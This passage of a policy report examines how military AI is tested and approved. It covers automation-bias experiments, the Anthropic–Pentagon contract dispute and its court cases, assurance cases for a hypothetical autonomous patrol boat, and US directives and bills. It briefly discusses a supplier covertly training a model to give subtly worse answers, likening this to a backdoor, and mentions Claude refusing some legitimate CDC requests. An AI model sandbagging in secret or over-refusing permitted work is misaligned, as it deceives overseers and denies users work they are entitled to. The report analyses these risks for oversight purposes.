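The test also has to be large enough. If the planning assistant answers 299 test problems without an error, the 3/n rule supports the claim that its error rate is below 1%. At 340 targets a day, that could still mean three or four wrong ones. The test has to be repeated for every new version, and versions arrive quickly now that the Pentagon wants each new leading model in use within 30 days of its release. On 1 May, the Pentagon also increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. If each released a model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to evaluate on every task. Kane and Chaudhry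 report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it.

### Human approval in experiments

Because so much is left untested, a great deal depends on the person who approves the advice. That person may rely on the machine more than its accuracy justifies, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion.

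Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) and algorithm aversion (relying too little on it) in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a teammate's advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

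The table shows how often people with different backgrounds in AI changed their answer after AI advice. The overall index combines the other three measures.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most, and those who knew the most followed it least. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, which further experience corrects. This finding suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make staff officers trust it more than they would with no training.

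But the percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad. In the practice rounds, people got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is more or less guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

A second study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looks at good and bad advice separately. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the picture.

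The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the risk in a round with wrong advice was roughly twice as high. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the researchers estimated this risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers who took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment allows for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

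Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure looks too high, because the published table seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times, and the table covers 516 rounds. Aversion is still a danger. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

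The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). An officer should trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. A misleading claim about testing would therefore weaken the officer's check on the advice as well as the evaluation.

Suppose a model makes 340 recommendations a day and 17 of them (5%) are wrong. If reviewers accept wrong advice as often as the cadets did, about 1.4 errors get through each day, or 54 over a 38-day campaign. If they accept it as often as the public did, about 118 get through over the campaign. Reviewers catch most of the errors in both cases, but the number left is large given that each one could endanger a building full of people.

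Conditions in a headquarters are probably worse than in the survey. The cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw advice, whereas an analyst using Maven starts from the software's label. The survey's advice was also wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust a system that usually worked, fit that pattern.

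Checking 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each takes 167 hours of work, which would require seven people reviewing nonstop for 24 hours, or 21 people in eight-hour shifts. An air force can staff this, but only if it plans for the reviewers. According to CSIS, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven with about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Those 20 people also had work other than checking targets.

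Commanders can test reviewers in training by slipping 60 wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many they catch. They could also make reviewers record their own judgement first, as the survey did, at least for targets near homes or schools. This extra step would slow the campaign, which is a drawback when targets move.

### What intelligence agencies ask of analysis

Intelligence agencies had rules about advice long before language models. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%.

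These rules suit a language model's drafts fairly well because a reviewer can check whether the drafts follow some of them. If the harbour assistant writes that a smuggler is "likely" to come on each of 100 nights, and smugglers come on only 20 of them, its drafts fail the standard however well they read. Sources are easier to check because a program can confirm that each cited report exists, but a person still has to judge whether the report supports the conclusion.

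The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published an AI ethics framework in 2020. Under the framework, agencies should decide where a person must exercise judgement and who is accountable, test each system for its intended use, track its versions, document its limits and review it periodically. These steps cover most of the bounds above. But the framework is only guidance, and it was written four years before Claude arrived on classified networks, so it gives no error rate or sample size for a general-purpose model.

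### The dispute over suppliers' limits

Suppliers can also restrict a model's use by contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon worked under those terms until autumn 2025, when it asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

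According to GAO, the Pentagon's new AI strategy in January 2026 redefined Responsible AI, the department's approach to safe and trustworthy systems, to mean using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. It refused, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of Pentagon systems.

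Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, much as an engine maker might say its engine isn't safe above a certain temperature. On surveillance, Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so allowing any lawful use would be a weak limit. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms didn't suit the department.

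The government has a serious argument that it should decide how the military uses these models, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but can't remove a supplier's management. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that operational uncertainty arises whenever a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Some refusals are accidental. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

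The government also worried that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. The evidence in the California case is one-sided. Once the model is installed, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Only the contract forbade the two uses, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

The next version is harder to assess, because Anthropic could train limits into it without saying so. Testers who ask the right questions can find a model that refuses openly, but they could easily miss one that gives subtly worse answers in rare circumstances, for the same reason that they could miss a backdoor. This risk applies to every supplier, though, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic in particular.

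Two courts have ruled differently, under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no real evidence of that risk. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that "we are very close here" on a contract. She ruled that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere, but that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

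On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions but held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The judges responded to the argument that Anthropic can't touch an installed model by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

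Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her reading of what a security designation is for seems the better one. A buyer who dislikes the terms can decline to buy, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority answered that Claude was already inside many contractors' products, and that separating risky uses from harmless ones would have taken time the Pentagon didn't want to spend.

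On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

Whoever wins the dispute, the contract was a weak way to keep Claude on task, because it depended on the Pentagon complying and on Anthropic finding out if it didn't. Removing the contract leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may also learn less from its suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and suppliers that have watched this dispute have a reason not to raise them now. The Pentagon could ask each supplier for a written list of the tasks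 on which its model is unreliable, as it would for an engine, and still decide for itself whether to use the model for those tasks.

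## Deciding whether a system may be fielded

By the time the patrol boat is ready for service, its developers have trial logs, a few proofs, a red team's report and a record of corrected faults. The harbourmaster must use these to decide whether the boat may enter service. No single document is enough, because each covers only part of the boat's behaviour and some are worthless without the others. For example, a perfect trial record means little if nobody can show that the boat will go to sea with the same software that was tested.

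### An assurance case for the patrol boat

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its writers break one main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and record the doubts that remain. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents its assurance case as a tree, with claims in rectangles, the method of reasoning in parallelograms and evidence in circles.

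The main claim about the boat might be that in daylight, with waves under 1.5 metres, it crosses its boundary less than once in 100,000 hours. As in the test plan described earlier, the argument multiplies how often the network heads for the boundary by how often the monitor fails to stop it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network heads for the boundary less than once in 100 hours | 300 hours of patrols in which it never did | Most of those hours were calm |
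| The monitor fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches | 2,995 staged approaches without a failure | The propeller was clean every time |
| The monitor works equally well when the network goes wrong | Separate position receivers and a radar check against the pier | Jamming could affect both receivers |
| The boat in service matches the boat in the trials | Frozen weights and a record of the software version | A repair could change how it brakes |

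The last column is the most useful. For example, the assumption of a clean propeller matters because, as the earlier calculation showed, weed can make the boat overshoot the line by nearly 19 metres. The designers can make the monitor act at 110 metres instead of 90, but they can't remove the doubt until somebody shows that weed never reduces the braking further. A short braking test before each patrol would probably be enough.

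Small doubts also add up. Suppose the harbourmaster is 95% sure of each of the four claims. If the doubts don't overlap, the chance that all four claims are true is only:

1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80

To be 95% sure of the main claim however the doubts overlap, the harbourmaster needs to be almost 99% sure of each smaller one.

British nuclear plants and military aircraft have long needed safety cases, and a bad one can be worse than none. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the hazard that destroyed it. Whoever reviews the patrol boat's case should therefore start with the doubts, and shouldn't work for the team that built the boat.

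### Arguing a neural network through the airworthiness handbook

*MIL-HDBK-516C*, the US military's list of airworthiness criteria, assumes that engineers can check an aircraft's control function directly, which they can't do for most neural networks. Rowanhill and colleagues, including Hobbs of the wingman study, asked whether an assurance case could replace that check for a network whose commands all pass through a safety filter.

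The handbook's usual reasoning runs like this:

controller verified + vehicle verified → aircraft airworthy

The filter allows a different argument:

simpler checks on the controller + filter verified + simpler checks on the vehicle → aircraft airworthy

The team searched the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems for criteria that a complicated network couldn't easily meet using the listed methods, and found two.

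Under the first, 14.3.3, engineers evaluate the software to eliminate its contribution to hazards. The argument succeeds only in part here, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. On the patrol boat, it would cover crossing the boundary but not failing to report a ship.

The second, 15.2.3, concerns how engineers plan to verify all the functions of the combined system. The team listed no limitation for it, but the system can still fail the checks in a sound plan.

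The most useful part of the study is its list of evidence. For each limit that the filter enforces, the team would want a written constraint signed off by an authority, a model of the vehicle that engineers have compared with a more detailed simulation, and a table of the largest disturbances. They would also want the known delays, a reviewed derivation of the mathematics, and tests of awkward cases. Most of these correspond to a way the boat's filter could go wrong. For instance, if the filter doesn't account for the one-second delay, the boat stops 15 metres too late.

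The team defines a safe command as one that, if carried out correctly, keeps the vehicle within its limits for as long as the network and filter stay in uninterrupted control. The argument therefore doesn't cover failures such as a jammed rudder. It must also be possible to satisfy all the limits at once, and the boat caught between the boundary and a ferry closing from behind had no throttle setting that did so. Engineers would have to show by analysis that such conflicts can't happen, but some vehicles can encounter them.

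The study's argument concerned an abstract design, so no real aircraft depended on the conclusion. The study also left hardware faults to the handbook's ordinary methods. It is a good template for an applicant, but it can't show that an airworthiness authority would accept the result.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

In the United States, the rules for fielding a system depend on whether it is armed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but exempts unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines.

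| Version of the patrol boat | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Unarmed; reports vessels | Nothing |
| Armed; an operator selects every target, and it has no autonomous mode | Testing, but no senior review |
| Armed; selects drones attacking a staffed naval base in a sudden or mass attack, while an operator supervises | Testing, but no senior review |
| Armed; selects and attacks hostile boats by itself | Testing and two senior reviews |

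The first review comes before formal development and the second before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved.

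The testing duties apply to all three armed versions. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. The services must also test later changes and watch for new conditions that call for more testing. These duties are right, but the policy attaches no number to "sufficient", so an officer could reasonably read it as requiring 30 failure-free missions or 3,000. The policy leaves the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

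The exemption for the unarmed boat makes sense in a policy about weapons. But the boat can still run over a swimmer, so the ordinary safety standard has to cover that risk.

A harder problem is that two boats with identical software can fall in different rows, because the second row depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly find and track targets by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. If a single setting separates the two modes, the reviewers should ask who can change it.

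The definitions leave other gaps. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a case described in Just Security, the tanks scatter before a swarm of drones arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, or whether that counts as selecting new targets. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. In 2016, American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation.

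The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, which the paper identifies as a loophole.

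A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised text appeared to be public by early December.

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it would cover the unarmed patrol boat. Under it, named Responsible AI Senior Officers answer for how their parts of the ministry use AI. Their published report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), presents good governance as the basis for AI that society will accept. Naming a responsible person helps, provided that person has the staff to check a project and the authority to refuse it.

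### What happens in practice

In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not.

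GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these gaps are across the department. The answers also came from the offices themselves, and an office that promises monitoring may not do it well. Still, a "don't know" about who will monitor a system is worrying. The survey closed five months before the Pentagon adopted its January 2026 strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps.

Some offices would have struggled to supply the evidence for an assurance case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models gave too little information about their data and algorithms. A buyer can demand some of that information in the contract. But GAO found that the Pentagon's policies didn't require staff to collect lessons from AI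 purchases, such as which contract terms on testing are effective.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI office, which should help, is short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing shortage.

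The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a reason to want it to pass, so somebody outside the service should be able to check, even though this probably duplicates some of the service's own testing.

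### The argument over speed

Hegseth's January strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It called for new leading models to reach users within 30 days of release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described the June memorandum as an order to speed up adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

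Hegseth has applied the same thinking to uncrewed systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he created a portfolio manager for them in the summer. By November he had issued guidance meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Delaying a system can also hurt people, which those who write safety rules can easily forget. Suppose a crewed launch makes two patrols a day in the harbour and somebody on it gets hurt on 1 patrol in 365, or twice a year. To show with 95% confidence that the patrol boat hurts people less often than that, its developers need about 1,090 patrols without an injury. At two patrols a day, that takes 18 months, during which the launch's crew can expect three injuries. If the boat is in fact much safer, fielding it at the start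 would have prevented most of those injuries. Waiting may do more harm in a war, when the launch's crew may face an enemy as well as bad weather.

After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force defended its programme by saying that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations. This is a good argument for testing early and hard, but it supports early fielding only if the tests have gone well. It fails if the fielding date stays fixed regardless of the test results, because a fault found a week before that date would go into service with the system.

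Basumallik and colleagues think the January strategy "seemingly prized speed above all else". They contrast it with the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks such as data poisoning. Another critique, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urges Congress to write protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations into the 2027 act. Putting them in law matters because the strategy's board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not a statute.

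The 30-day rule can still allow decent testing if there are enough testers. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to mark one patrol plan from the harbour's planning assistant. One person can mark 300 plans in 100 hours, well within the month, and a perfect score would be evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Evidence for a rate below 0.1% would require a perfect score on 3,000 plans, which would take 1,000 hours to mark, or about six people working full time for the month. They would have to repeat the work for the next model. A department that wants both speed and confidence therefore needs more testers, but the Pentagon has been cutting their numbers.

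Fielding a system quickly is easier to justify if it drafts supply requests than if it ranks targets. The approving officer can also approve a system for limited use. For example, the harbourmaster could let the boat patrol in daylight at 9.5 metres per second, with the launch standing by, and collect evidence from real work. Those patrols would provide little evidence about fast patrols at night, so the harbourmaster should extend the permission only as the evidence covers more conditions.

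### The bills in Congress

The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year within the department, and that the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. The Maven platform would easily qualify, but the patrol boat would not, because it has only a handful of operators. The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, since an armed boat with one operator can do more harm than a chatbot used by 500 clerks.

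The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would go much further. It would legally require reviews before development and before fielding, for AI capabilities as well as weapons. It would also require that monitoring be set up before fielding to detect changes in the system's surroundings, data and use. The operational test office would have to make sure that every covered system works against an adaptive enemy, however the Pentagon bought it.

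The bill is weaker than the directive in some details. It gives both reviews to the under secretary for research, who would consult the vice chairman before fielding, while the directive requires three officials to agree. Since August 2025, the same under secretary has overseen the office in charge of AI adoption, so one person would be responsible both for speeding up adoption and for stopping it. The directive's arrangement seems better. Each approval under the bill would also last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A boat that gets new software every month could go through 36 versions in that time, and a test office that has been reduced in size would decide which ones need new tests.

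One exception in the bill addresses the drawbacks of delay. The secretary could field a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. That finding would need the same kind of evidence as the comparison between the boat and the launch. The bill also keeps the directive's exemption for unarmed platforms.

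The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this bill into its draft of the 2027 defence act in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. That would fix part of the problem of lost lessons. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to pick nuclear targets. The House draft was less detailed. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying which commander or operator authorises, supervises and can end each use of force.

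The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the test office's deputy directors, an alternative testing route for some programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The committee's June rules will bind the Pentagon only if the version that becomes law includes them.

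### Questions for the approving officer

Whatever Congress decides, someone will have to approve a particular boat before it goes to sea. That person may have only an afternoon to read the file and no training in neural networks, but can still ask useful questions.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What would a recording show if the boat had failed at its task? | "We'd know it if we saw it" |
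| Is this the exact version you tested? | "Nearly" |
| How many trials took place in conditions like ours, and how many failed? | A total that comes only from simulation, or that leaves out the failures |
| If the network is wrong, what stops the boat, and what does it share with the network? | "The monitor", when both use the same receiver |
| How far does the boat travel before an operator can stop it? | "The operator will step in", with no measured time or distance |
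| Who tried to make it fail, for how long, and with what access? | "Nobody outside the project" |
| Who will check its work in service, and who can withdraw it? | "We don't know yet" |
| What are you still unsure about? | "Nothing" |

If evidence is missing, the developers can gather it, or the officer can approve a smaller job that doesn't depend on it. In an emergency, a commander may decide to use the boat without that evidence. The approval should then name the missing evidence, the person who accepted the risk and the date the permission ends, so that a decision made under pressure doesn't become permanent by default.

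The officer should also decide in advance what would reverse the approval. If the patrol boat really crosses its boundary only once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crossing in its first 1,000 hours is about 1%. A crossing that early could be bad luck, but an error in the assurance case is much more likely. The boat should return to port while somebody finds the error.
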